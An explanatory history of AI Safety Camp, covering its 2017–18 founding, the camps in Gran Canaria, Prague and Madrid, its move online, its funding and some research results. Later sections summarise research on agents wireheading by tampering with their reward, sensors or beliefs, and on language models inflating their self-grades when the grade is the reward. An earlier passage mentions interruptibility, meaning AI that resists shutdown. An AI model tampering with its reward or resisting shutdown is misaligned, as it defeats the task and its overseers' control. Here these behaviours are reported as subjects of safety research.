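# The founding of AI Safety Camp by Linda Linsefors, Remmelt Ellen and their co-organisers, and its move online

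## How the camp began, November 2017 to February 2018

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a programme in which people new to AI safety research work on projects in small teams. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. One part of it, AI alignment, aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Linda Linsefors, a physicist by training, had the idea for the camp in November 2017. She ran the first edition, AISC1, in Gran Canaria in April 2018 with Remmelt Ellen, Tom McGrath, Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson, all of them volunteers. Later in-person camps took place in Prague and Madrid, and the programme moved online in 2020. The founders and several of the early donors came from the networks of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing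 good.

### Entering the field in 2017

Very few people worked on AI safety at the time. *Announcing AASAA* (2017), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, put the number of researchers at about 50. Wiblin, in an undated profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put the number of people at fewer than 100 worldwide. The LessWrong post described the path into the field as "lonely, arduous, long, and uncertain". Newcomers had to learn each idea from the paper that first presented it, usually with nobody to ask, and might then find that their work was not good enough to earn a salary.

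Linsefors has recalled that when she began studying AI safety in 2017, 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI all had public reading guides, and that she found the last of these very useful. Much less was available to people who had finished the reading. MIRI, a non-profit research group, ran a summer fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, but it was too small to take everyone who wanted to try. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), that year's programme lasted 16 days and took 14 people, from undergraduates to assistant professors. It was partly a crash course in MIRI's own research, and MIRI had gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 round.

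Experienced researchers had little time to train anyone. *Taking AI Risk Seriously* (2018), a write-up of advice from the researcher Andrew Critch, seemed to one reader to imply that people should enter the field by saving enough money to live on, studying hard alone, publishing something, and hoping that somebody notices. In a comment, the reader objected that this would lose talented people for arbitrary reasons, such as becoming depressed when working on extinction risks in isolation. Its author replied that the advice was for a subset of people, agreed that the field had a "mentorship bottleneck", and named AI Safety Camp and the MIRI fellowship as the kind of programme the field needed.

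### From a conference to a team

The fullest account of the founding is a report on the first camp that Linsefors co-wrote in June 2018. She wanted to find AI safety researchers to work alongside in a supportive environment. She decided to go to EA Global, the effective altruism movement's upcoming conference in London, to look for a "multiplayer solution", one that would also help others in her position. After trying out ideas on people in the corridors, she had a vague plan for a research retreat. She would rent a venue, invite others, and attempt some research with them.

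McGrath happened to overhear Linsefors describing the idea at an open office hour held by the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, and joined to explore it further. Linsefors met Ellen while both were staying in London, and they set up a Facebook group and a form for registering interest. Schoots and Kristoffersson found the group and joined the first organisers' call. The core team was complete within a week.

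The team then held regular video calls about the format, name and place. The 2018 report gives two reasons for the quick start. Each member had taken the initiative to get in touch, so the team was perhaps unusually dedicated, and the organisers made a point of deciding quickly what to do next and who would do it. This is the organisers' view of themselves, but the dates support it, since they went from a conversation at a conference to a published plan in under three months.

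Linsefors had the idea for the camp, and a group created it. Their later descriptions of themselves agree with this. Ellen's profile on the funding site Manifund, under the name remmelt, says he "helped launch" the first camp. In *Nandi Schoots*, a profile at the research training programme MATS, Schoots describes herself as one of its main organisers. All five can fairly be called co-founders, and Linsefors the initiator, but none of the other four is "the founder". Linsefors has written that the programme started in 2017, which fits the idea and the first planning, though the first camp took place in April 2018.

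### The five organisers

Most of what is known about the founders' backgrounds comes from the short biographies in their project proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp* (2018).

Linsefors had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Université Grenoble Alpes, for work on loop quantum gravity. She worked at the Integrated Science Lab in Umeå, Sweden, where she developed tools for analysing how information flows through networks. She had been studying AI and AI safety online for about a year and hoped to move to AI safety full time. She later did her own research and wrote about which research others should do.

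McGrath led the teams' preparation. He was a doctoral student in mathematics at Imperial College London, working on statistical models of animal behaviour, and had run a study group on deep learning there. In January 2018 he was due to start an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He later spent about four years at DeepMind and then co-founded Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. MATS's *Thomas McGrath* lists him as Goodfire's chief scientist.

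Ellen took on meetings and logistics, which was close to his day job as operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands. He also oversaw planning at RAISE, a volunteer project to build an online course in AI safety, and was an intern in a research group on autonomous systems as part of his bachelor's degree. He has been an organiser of the camp for the longest time. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* describes him as coordinating the camp's projects on stopping or pausing AI development, and Linsefors as an adviser taking a break from organising.

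Schoots ran the interviews and the programme. She had a research master's degree in pure mathematics from Leiden, with a thesis in category theory. She worked as a data scientist in the Netherlands while she moved towards AI safety through a study group and RAISE. She has since completed a doctorate in London and become a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford.

Kristoffersson was the "international connector", in charge of contacts abroad. He was the organiser with experience of running a large project, having led 30 software engineers at Ericsson across seven cities on two continents. He had also done contract work for the Future of Humanity Institute and was collaborating with Convergence on strategy for reducing existential risk. *Announcing Convergence Analysis* (2024) presents Convergence as a research institute with a team of ten. Kristoffersson became its chief executive.

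None of the five organisers was an established AI safety researcher in early 2018. Their experience was close to that of the people they hoped to recruit, so they wrote a plan that did not involve teaching anyone.

### The February 2018 proposal

The organisers' first idea was to hold the camp in July 2018, in Berlin or the UK. In the Facebook group, Maia Pasek, who died before the camp took place, suggested Las Palmas in Gran Canaria. The island was cheap and warm, and people there could help find a venue, so the organisers decided to test the format on a small pilot group in April and keep July for the main event.

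They published the plan on LessWrong and had reposted it on the EA Forum by 2 February, with a deadline of 12 February for applications to the pilot. Its overall purpose was to give would-be researchers an "on-ramp" into productive work. Under that heading it set out four aims:

1. Get people started on concrete research intended to lead to published papers.
2. Use experts' time efficiently, since few experts were available to train or organise newcomers.
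3. Create a clear path from being interested or concerned to being an active researcher.
4. Test a new way of starting up a research field that is short of trained people.

The last aim went beyond AI safety. The organisers thought the effective altruism movement would face the same shortage each time it took up a young cause. They also thought a camp might help start a research community where none existed, and gave China as an example.

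The plan called for about 20 researchers in teams of three to five. Before the start, participants would propose projects in four areas: agent foundations (the theory of what it means for a system to reason and act towards goals), the safety of machine learning, policy and strategy, and human values. Experts from existing organisations would help turn these proposals into open questions that a team could answer in the time available. Participants would then form teams around the questions and explore them online from April to July, for five to ten hours a week, mostly in their own time but with a weekly meeting. Over twelve weeks that comes to 60 to 120 hours each, about as much work as the in-person camp that would follow. There, the teams would spend two weeks turning their exploratory work into first drafts of papers. The organisers reasoned that people could explore a question separately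 but would need intensive communication to finish a project. A fixed fortnight was also easier for most participants to manage than a longer full-time commitment.

While teams were choosing and shaping their projects, an adviser would spend one or two sessions of several hours commenting on proposals. At the end, the adviser would comment on draft papers, much as a peer reviewer does. In between, the teams worked mostly on their own. The organisers chose this arrangement partly because informal enquiries had suggested that experts would agree to it but that continuous support would be harder to get, and partly because they wanted participants to become as independent as possible.

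The proposal describes an imagined case in which several applicants mention interruptibility, the problem of building an AI system that does not resist or avoid being switched off. They read each other's ideas, form a team, and decide to test several approaches in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment like those DeepMind had recently released for testing safety problems. Advisers point out which approaches cannot work. The team starts coding, finds that it needs a new gridworld, and gets some tips from a DeepMind engineer through its adviser. At the camp it solves technical problems that it could not solve remotely and writes a draft, and a workshop at a major machine learning conference accepts the paper. The example assumes that everything goes right, and it depends on the adviser having the right contacts when the team needs them.

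The organisers committed to three targets. By the end of the camp, three out of five teams should have initial results and a first draft that the advisers found promising. Within six months, there should be at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising. Within a year, at least three participants should have obtained funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy.

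The organisers deserve credit for writing down numbers and dates in advance. The first two targets are still subjective, because the proposal does not say who in the research community would judge what counts as "promising". The third is easy to check but hard to interpret, because many of those who came to the first camp were already junior researchers or had already decided on the career, and some would presumably have found funding or a post anyway. The organisers reported that the first camp met this target in less than a month, which probably reflects who applied as much as what the camp did for them.

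### What the format could not do

The organisers said that choosing a research question was one of the steps most likely to go wrong. A project had to be feasible in a short time, close to existing work, and easy to divide among several people. They admitted that these conditions push teams towards incremental research and away from completely new approaches.

They replied that the "future work" and "open questions" sections of published safety papers already contain plenty of useful problems that fit, such as comparing several solutions to one of DeepMind's gridworld problems. They also replied that the camp existed partly to produce researchers, who could go on to riskier and less incremental work later. The first reply seems right, though only a partial answer, because the field was small and had left much undone. The second depended on what participants would do years afterwards. None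 of the three targets could show whether they had moved on to riskier work, since a former participant with a grant for low-risk, incremental work would count as a success.

Unlike a summer school, the camp had no teachers. Participants needed enough knowledge to do research together, but no single member had to have research experience or know every relevant fact, since teammates could fill the gaps. The organisers wanted people who already accepted the general ideas of AI alignment, rather than outsiders who needed persuading that it matters. They thought that converting researchers from neighbouring fields was a very different project that would mix badly with this one. They suggested the camp as a quick way for people to find out whether research suited them, without the years that a master's degree or doctorate takes, but not as a full replacement for either.

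The organisers changed the schedule in the proposal within a few weeks. They had reserved a flat for 12 people for the April pilot, but 32 researchers applied in February, most with strong applications. So the organisers booked an entire hostel and moved the full camp from July to April. This gave them three fewer months to plan and left the teams about six weeks for the online work.

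## The in-person camps in Gran Canaria, Prague and Madrid, 2018 to 2019

Because the organisers brought the full camp forward to April, they were late at every step, rushed out documents, and booked the hostel in Las Palmas without comparing enough alternatives. They called these mistakes costly in the June 2018 report that Linsefors co-wrote, and collected many more lessons in a 14-page internal document.

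According to the public report, the organisers accepted 25 of the 32 applicants, and four of those accepted could not come, which leaves 21. But AI Safety Camp's own record of its editions lists 31 applicants, 27 accepted and 20 attending. Late changes could explain the difference, which is too small to affect any judgement of the camp.

### Teams and advisers

Every applicant had an interview call. Those accepted wrote down the topics they wanted to work on, then joined a series of calls in which five teams formed around the most popular ones. The teams spent the six weeks before the camp preparing online, so that they would not have to read papers at the camp. Each team decided how to use the time. Some divided up the reading, while others wrote research proposals and got comments from senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans of the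 Future of Humanity Institute.

The organisers later named two main faults, both in this phase. One was that they had accepted people on the condition that they found a team, so participants did not know for some time whether they had a place. It was hard to decide whether to pick people first and build teams around them, or form teams first and accept people who fitted, and topics could be chosen before or after either step. At the first camp the organisers tried to do everything at once. One team of five later split in two because one of its topics was too small for five people, and the organisers recommended a limit of four. Participants rated team formation 3.39 out of 5, and only the food scored lower.

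The other fault was that many senior researchers were slow to answer requests for advice, despite the hopes in the February proposal. If the organisers waited until the teams had topics, the answers might come too late to help, but writing earlier meant asking people who did not specialise in those topics. The organisers had no time to work out a strategy, so the teams had to contact advisers themselves. This mattered because an adviser was the main outside check on whether a question was worth asking.

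### The programme in Las Palmas

The camp ran from 12 to 22 April 2018. The organisers planned it in three arcs, with a workload that rose gradually and then eased off, so that teams could work intensively without burning out.

The first arc began with an opening ceremony on the day of arrival. The teams then did research for two full days, and on day 4 they presented their research ideas and had half a day off. The second arc included most of the support sessions, on days 5 and 6, and ended with a free day. In the third arc, the teams worked from day 8 to day 10, with a discussion of careers on day 9 and final presentations on day 10. On day 11 people filled in feedback forms and left.

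The support sessions were meant to find what was holding a team up. In "research ducking", one person explains a problem aloud to a partner, much as programmers explain faulty code to a rubber duck. In "Hamming circles", members of a small group take turns discussing the most important problem each of them faces, and these groups mixed people from different teams. A few participants found the sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions took up daylight hours that the teams wanted for research. The organisers suggested making them optional and moving them to the evening.

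Anne Wissemann and Ben Sancetta, who had worked as mentors at rationality workshops, were there to help with personal problems and conflicts within teams. People got on well, so the two held only a few one-to-one conversations. Participants used a blackboard in the dining room to arrange yoga, hikes and a talk on DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero.

The camp cost €11,572, or €579 for each of 20 participants. That leaves out some items that the organisers paid for themselves, and all of their unpaid work. There were four donors:

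- Lotta and Claes Linsefors gave €4,000.
- Greg Colbourn, who was setting up free accommodation for researchers at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, gave €3,430.
- MIRI gave €3,223.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism gave €2,961.

About €2,100 was left over, and it went towards the next camp.

### The first camp's results

By June the organisers had some results to report. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had funded the team working on bounded rationality (reasoning with limited time and computing power) to continue. A second team, Safe AF, was writing a paper on Newcomblike environments; the paper came out more than two years later. A third team had written a blog post about side effects in gridworlds and was preparing to offer its code to DeepMind's public collection. At least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation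 or confidence.

The organisers assessed themselves against two of the proposal's three targets. They did not mention the third, which was to have three promising first drafts by the end of the camp. The camp almost certainly missed that target, since only one paper was in preparation a month later.

The organisers had aimed for three draft papers that the research community found promising. They said it was too soon to tell whether they had succeeded, but that success looked plausible. Later evidence suggests otherwise. AI Safety Camp's list of outputs has one paper from the first camp, the gridworld software, and a personal blog post, about a quarter of which its author attributed to work at the camp. The list relies on people sending in their work and would not include unpublished drafts, but three promising drafts would probably have left more of a record than this.

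The organisers counted only their target for funding or research roles as met. That target required three people, and Christiano's grant to a single team could account for most or all of them. The grant was a success for that team but weak evidence about the format, since the camp could still have met the target if the other four teams had achieved nothing.

Despite these results, participants rated the camp highly, giving it 4.75 out of 5 overall and 4.5 for the research period. The organisers were exhausted, and most of them had no intention of leading a second camp soon. Some participants took over, working with the Czech Association for Effective Altruism.

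### Prague and Madrid

The second camp took place in Loutí, in the countryside near Prague. Its organisers were Johannes Heidecke, Jan Kulveit, Jiří Nadvorník, Kristina Nemcova, Wissemann and Jessica Cooper, with Ellen as an adviser. Cooper had been on the gridworld team in Gran Canaria. Linsefors and Schoots came back as researchers.

Ellen returned as an organiser for the third camp, along with Heidecke, Nemcova, Sabrina Kavanagh, David Lindner, Fabian Steuer, Brandon Perry and Tomáš Gavenčiak. Seven of the organisers also had places as participants, and five of them had been participants before. The original plan was to hold the camp at the EA Hotel in Blackpool in about March 2019, but it took place in Spain from 26 April to 5 May. The organisers' record gives the location as Madrid, but *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) thanks the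 organisers of the camp "in Avila, Spain". Ávila is a city north-west of Madrid. The organisers had called the camp in Loutí "Prague", so they probably named this one after the nearest large city too, but neither source names a venue.

The figures below come from the organisers' record. Scores are averages out of 5, based on 20 forms from Gran Canaria, 21 from Prague and 25 from Madrid.

| | Gran Canaria (AISC1) | Prague (AISC2) | Madrid (AISC3) |
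|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12–22 April 2018 | 4–14 October 2018 | 26 April–5 May 2019 |
| Applicants | 31 | 57 | 69 |
| Accepted | 27 | 37 | 40 |
| Attended | 20 | 27 | 28 |
| Teams | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Cost per participant | €579 | €547 | €750 |
| Choice of topics | 4.17 | 3.19 | 3.92 |
| Team formation | 3.39 | 3.95 | 4.27 |
| Research period | 4.5 | 4.48 | 4.23 |
| Camp overall | 4.75 | 4.76 | 4.46 |

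Team formation improved at each camp, so the new organisers seem to have made progress on the first of the two faults. In Prague, however, the score for choosing topics fell sharply. Comments from participants there suggest a reason. One wrote that many topics described an interesting area but not what the group wanted to find out, and proposed that each team be required to state a research question before anyone joined it. Another had ended up in a team of people whose preferences had not fitted anywhere else.

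Dropouts made this worse. The ten Prague teams had an average of 2.7 members at the camp, while 14 of the 20 people who answered a question about ideal team size chose four. One participant said they had "effectively lost half our team" and praised a teammate for working hard throughout.

Support from senior researchers was still uneven. One Prague team got detailed comments from three advisers, but a member of another had been led to expect more help than they received. Participants also found the online preparation too light, and several asked for deadlines, small compulsory deliverables or regular check-ins. But most were enthusiastic about the ten days in Loutí. One called them some of the most productive days of their life, and another described the likely outcome as "presentable, but not publishable results".

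The Madrid camp is harder to judge. The organisers later wrote that it was "probably our least well-organised edition". When they talked to the participants who seemed more advanced, such as those who had already published with a researcher at an AI safety organisation, the responses were mixed. An experienced researcher and organiser came to the rough conclusion that the camp was "on the edge of fundable".

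The responses on the feedback forms were milder. The overall score fell by 0.3, but participants rated the preparation and the information they received more highly than at either earlier camp. Both accounts could be right. Newcomers to the field gain contacts and a first project from a camp like this, even if the research is modest. People who already have collaborators give up ten days of their own work, and they have a better idea of what good research looks like. For a funder deciding whether the research justified €750 a head, the second group's opinion is probably more informative, though it rests on a few conversations.

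The amount of published work also varied. The organisers' list has entries for two of the five Gran Canaria teams, eight of the ten Prague teams and four of the nine Madrid teams. Most entries are blog posts or software. The Prague teams produced two papers, one on AI governance and the policymaking process and one on detecting corrupted rewards. Some entries are only loosely connected to the camp. According to a comment on the list, Kulveit's post about human values probably owes little to work done in Prague.

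### Side effects in gridworlds, 2018

Cooper, Karol Kubicki, Gavin Leech and McGrath made up the gridworld team in Gran Canaria. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer has to say what the agent should achieve, but can hardly list everything it should leave alone. For example, an agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no incentive to avoid a vase in its path.

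In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had turned this and seven other safety problems into small test worlds. In their side-effects world, the agent moves one square at a time across a board, and a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. If it takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, while a slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent could move it back. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner. An agent trained only on the visible reward takes the shortest route and does badly on the hidden score.

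The Gran Canaria team built more worlds of this kind, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli used two of them among the five test worlds in *Conservative Agency* (2019). In one, the agent should reach the goal without bumping into a person pacing near its route. In the other, the agent should let a moving pallet reach a person. An agent with no concern for side effects may hit the person in the first world, while an agent that tries to keep everything as it was may block the pallet in the second.

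Turner and his colleagues used these worlds to test a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The agent has its main reward $R$ and a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each extra function $i$, it estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the most reward it could still collect under that function after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. It then compares this with the value of doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

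$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

An action that greatly increases or reduces what the agent could achieve later gets a large penalty. A larger $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious. The comparison with doing nothing matters in the pallet world because, if the agent compared each situation with the starting position instead, the pallet's ordinary movement would count as a change, and the agent could have a reason to stop it. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random extra functions were enough for the agent to behave carefully, without being given a definition of a side effect.

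In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) used another of the team's worlds, in which a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. They gave their agent extra reward for remaining able to complete other tasks later, some of which would need an intact vase. An ordinary agent broke the vase in every episode, while theirs never did when it calculated the extra reward exactly. This was an easy test, because an older method that rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting position also saved the vase. The two methods did perform differently in the harder box world from DeepMind's own collection.

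The team's contribution was modest but useful. Four people, one of them an organiser, made simple tests that specialists adopted within about two years. The February proposal had imagined a similar gridworld project, but one that also produced a conference paper. Researchers still use the penalty that Turner and his colleagues tried out in the team's worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust $\lambda$ while a system is running, with guarantees on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

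### Wireheading, 2019

Arushi Majha, Sayan Sarkar and Davide Zagami did most of the work for their paper at the third camp and posted it in June 2019, less than seven weeks after the camp ended. They did get outside advice on this project, including comments on their proposal from two established researchers, Tom Everitt and Vanessa Kosoy, and many discussions with Gavenčiak.

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their own brains through electrodes. In AI it means that an agent tampers with the machinery that produces its reward and neglects the task. Much of the theory of the time could not describe this because it used idealised agents such as AIXI. AIXI has unlimited computing power and is completely separate from its environment, so its actions cannot alter its own sensors or memory. A real robot is part of the world it acts on. Nobody had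 a satisfactory theory of agents that are fully "embedded" in this way, so the team started with AIXI and moved its parts into the environment a few at a time.

At each stage they drew a diagram of causes and effects. An agent has a reason to tamper with a part only if that part affects its reward. This gave them six possible targets, in three pairs:

1. The agent can overwrite the reward signal, or change the function that calculates it.
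2. If the reward depends on what the agent observes, it can fake its observations or alter how it makes them. A cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can close its eyes.
3. If the reward depends on what the agent believes, closing its eyes no longer helps, because the robot still believes the dirt is there. But a robot that can edit its own memory could write in the belief that the room is clean, or change the procedure by which it forms beliefs.

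The third pair is the most interesting, because other researchers had proposed rewarding beliefs as a remedy for the second. The team were unsure whether an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability would have any reason to corrupt them.

They then simulated the first four cases, using an existing demonstration for one and building the other three. An approximate version of AIXI searched a grid for a square that gave rewards. Stepping on a blue tile tampered with one of the agent's parts. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went for the blue tile. Majha and colleagues themselves wrote that wireheading is almost by definition the sensible choice for something that only maximises reward, so this result was close to inevitable. The experiments show that a planner will use a shortcut provided by the experimenter, but they do not test whether it could find one unaided.

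The paper also proposed that, roughly, an agent is vulnerable to wireheading if it would behave differently from an otherwise similar agent that has no access to its own parts. The team pointed out that this definition would wrongly include an agent that repaired a badly designed sensor. Majha and colleagues presented the work at an AI safety workshop in Macao in August 2019.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) cites the paper among earlier, mostly theoretical work on the problem. Africa and Ting trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers. On summarisation, where a good answer is hard to define, the models' grades exceeded their real accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was also the reward, and by about 0.55 when the reward came from an outside measure. The models were overconfident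 in both cases, but considerably more so when they controlled the reward.

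## The move online from 2020 and what it changed

The organisers planned the fourth camp (AISC4) as their first in North America. In *Application deadline EXTENDED to January 19th for AI Safety Camp* (2020) they offered free room and board in Toronto in early May, paid for by the Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within the Centre for Effective Altruism. Then the COVID-19 pandemic began, and they held the camp by video call from 1 to 10 May instead.

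According to AI Safety Camp's record of its editions, the organisers had planned to spend $40,253 but spent $11,162. The money left over paid for all of AISC5 in 2021, with $18,660 remaining.

In a brief reply to a donor on a later fundraising page, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen wrote that "COVID struck and we quickly switched to virtual". He named AISC4 and the Madrid camp as the two lowest-quality editions and said that both had run on very little money. The organisers did spend little on AISC4, but they had raised $40,014 for it, so the rushed switch explains its low quality better than a lack of funds does.

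Participants rated AISC4 3.83 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.46 for the Madrid camp. The scores are not quite comparable, because Madrid participants rated how they felt about the camp, while AISC4 participants rated how satisfied they were. Opinions also varied a good deal. Chris Leong, who took part in 2020, commented on Ellen's appeal that debating AI safety with such knowledgeable peers had been immensely valuable.

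### Why the camp stayed online

AISC4 was still a ten-day event, but AISC5 ran from 23 January to 30 May 2021, and participants fitted the work around jobs and degrees. The longer, part-time format was arguably a bigger change than the loss of the venue. Satisfaction rose to 4.16.

The organisers said they stayed online because people could join from their own time zone without giving up a job or a course, and money that would have gone on venues and flights could support participants' research time. AI Safety Camp also told donors in 2025 that the remote format brought in people from places such as India, far from the field's centres in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. While raising money for AISC10, the organisers said they might restart the in-person camp if they had enough funding, but they never had enough.

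Moving online saved a modest amount at first. AISC4 and AISC5 each cost about $465 per participant, less than any of the European camps. Running costs fell to $67 per participant at AISC6 in 2022.

AISC7 was the exception to the move online. In October 2022 the organisers invited 12 people to spend ten days at Loutí, the site of the second camp. Eleven came and one worked remotely. The camp cost about $2,000 per participant. The following month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and FTX money had paid for some of the camp's grants. The organisers froze $255,000 in case the bankruptcy estate demanded it back, and did not pay the stipends they had promised AISC7 participants. They also froze a year's salary for three staff.

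### Goal misgeneralisation, 2021

AISC5 had only 22 participants in 12 teams, but one of those teams started what is probably the camp's best-known research. LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* index lists two posts on "objective robustness" dated 23 June 2021, less than a month after AISC5 ended. The work became *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues.

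Their main example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from training which one its designers wanted. The team then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

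The CoinRun agent kept its skills in a new setting but used them to pursue the wrong goal. Agents that fail in new settings usually just become incompetent, which limits the harm they can do. The fault also differed from those that earlier camp teams had studied, because the reward in CoinRun was correct throughout. In the gridworlds from Gran Canaria, the designer had left something out of the reward, and in the wireheading paper the agent tampered with it.

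In a second game, the agent used keys to open chests, which gave the reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key worked well. When keys were plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it could use.

Langosco and colleagues found that the coin problem shrank greatly when as few as 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. That is encouraging, but this fix only helps designers who already know which two goals the agent might confuse.

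The 2018 proposal had assumed that people needed two intensive weeks together to finish a project, but this team, one of 12, managed without those weeks. The conference version came out a year after the camp, with David Krueger, an established academic, as last author, so work on the project continued after the camp ended.

### Research leads choose the teams

Up to AISC5, the organisers admitted people first, had them brainstorm ideas together, and then sorted them into teams by the ideas they liked. In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* (2025), Linsefors called this "kind of a mess" and said it was hard to coordinate and liable to produce teams whose members only superficially wanted the same thing. Participants in Prague had made similar complaints. At AISC6 mentors picked the topics, which helped, and the score for mentoring and feedback rose from 3.58 to 4.11. But senior people were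 scarce, and no other edition has relied on them.

Linsefors came back as an organiser for AISC8 in 2023, and that edition introduced the format the camp has used ever since. It works in this order:

1. Anyone with an idea and some research experience applies to be a research lead. (The organisers now say "project lead", as in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* (2025).)
2. The organisers give each applicant feedback and help turn the idea into a plan, with an intended output and an argument for why it would reduce the risk from AI.
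3. They publish the accepted plans together, and people apply to the projects they like.
4. Each research lead reads the applications, interviews candidates and picks a team.
5. The teams work part-time for about three months from January.

People now choose a topic that has already been defined. A research lead does not have to be the most senior member of the team or act as a mentor, so the camp can draw on many more people than a programme built around well-known researchers.

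The organisers also stopped judging which applicants suited which projects, a job they had done badly. Reviewers had often been unsure how to assess applicants for projects that needed particular skills, whereas research leads usually know who they want to work with. Linsefors credits this change, along with the simpler team formation, for the camp's growth. The numbers below are from AI Safety Camp's record, and the last two rows are averages out of 5. The record's AISC10 entry repeats AISC9's feedback, so the AISC10 feedback cells are blank.

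| | AISC4 (2020) | AISC5 (2021) | AISC6 (2022) | AISC8 (2023) | AISC9 (2024) | AISC10 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Applicants, excluding research leads | 36 | 39 | 229 | 219 | 240 | 418 |
| Participants, excluding research leads | 24 | 22 | 45 | 65 | 122 | 156 |
| Research leads admitted | – | – | – | 14 | 24 | 31 |
| Would contact a teammate for help | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.21 | 4.06 | 4.11 | – |
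| Would contact someone on another team | 3.28 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.50 | 2.50 | – |

Applications were almost flat between AISC6 and AISC9, yet participants nearly tripled while the number of organisers halved. I think the camp grew because it could take more of the people who were already applying. The jump in applications, from 39 to 229, came before the new format, so it needs another explanation, perhaps the mentors at AISC6.

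Growth had drawbacks. Willingness to recommend the camp fell from 8.68 out of 10 at AISC6 to 7.56 at AISC8, then recovered to 8.30. At AISC9, five projects were cancelled and 14 of the 122 team members left before the end. Linsefors also regrets that most participants no longer help to invent the projects, though she thinks the trade-off was worth it. Some research leads have let their teams decide what to do despite her warnings, and she would like more leads to do this if they are strong enough to handle it.

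### Contact between teams

Linsefors thinks the move online weakened networking because participants interacted less with other teams. The organisers ran activities to make up for this, but most participants were too busy with their projects and the rest of their lives to attend.

In the last row of the table, willingness to ask somebody on another team for help fell from 3.28 to 2.50, while willingness to ask a teammate hardly changed. Moving online cannot explain the fall, because all of those editions were online. Nobody asked the question in Gran Canaria, Prague or Madrid, so there is no in-person score to compare with. The change from ten full-time days to several part-time months is a more likely cause, as is the camp's size, since a participant at AISC9 could hardly have met everyone.

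On a related question, happiness with socialising did not fall after the move online. It was 3.31 out of 5 in Madrid and 3.39 at AISC4. This comparison is also weak, because the question is broader and Madrid was a poor edition. The scores do not establish Linsefors's claim, but it is still plausible because people in Las Palmas shared a hostel, meals and discussion groups that mixed the teams.

She thinks although people meet fewer others in the new arrangement, they benefit from working together for months and finding out whether they collaborate well. Her favourite example is AI Standards Lab, which began as an AISC8 project and continued as an organisation.

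### Funding appeals and the Arb assessment

After FTX collapsed, Linsefors and Ellen ran AISC9 as volunteers. They had $99,000 for participants' stipends but no money for salaries or another edition, and in January 2024 they published an appeal titled "This might be the last AI Safety Camp". Donors on Manifund responded with $65,500, and Ellen later reported that the organisers had found further money for back pay and AISC10 salaries. A year later they published another appeal, titled "We don't want to post again 'This might be the last AI Safety Camp'".

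The second appeal was for $300,000, which would have covered stipends for 40 projects. It raised $45,115, just above the $40,000 that Ellen had said would pay for 25 projects and two organisers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $30,000 through a smaller scheme but no main grant. Ellen passed on one explanation from the fund, which was that it had about 100 projects to consider and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community.

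The organisers had commissioned an evaluation from Arb Research, a consultancy. Arb surveyed alumni, traced their careers, and judged that 5 to 10% of participants had become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have entered the field. It compared that number with the camp's spending and made a preliminary estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

If the percentage is right, the cost is low. But the estimate depends on people's guesses about what they would have done without the camp, and a modest change in those guesses would double or halve the cost. It also counts researchers without assessing how good their research is. Arb had ties to the camp too, since two of its founders are alumni. One of them, Gavin Leech of the Gran Canaria gridworld team, stepped back and gave the main role to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. Ellen himself thought Arb's ties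 were close enough to treat the report with some caution.

AISC10 cost $189,000, according to Ellen's final accounts, including $110,000 for three organisers and $76,000 in stipends for research leads and people on low incomes. That is about $1,000 for each of roughly 187 participants, more than the Gran Canaria camp cost per head. The early camps were cheap largely because the organisers were unpaid.

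### The dispute over Ellen's views

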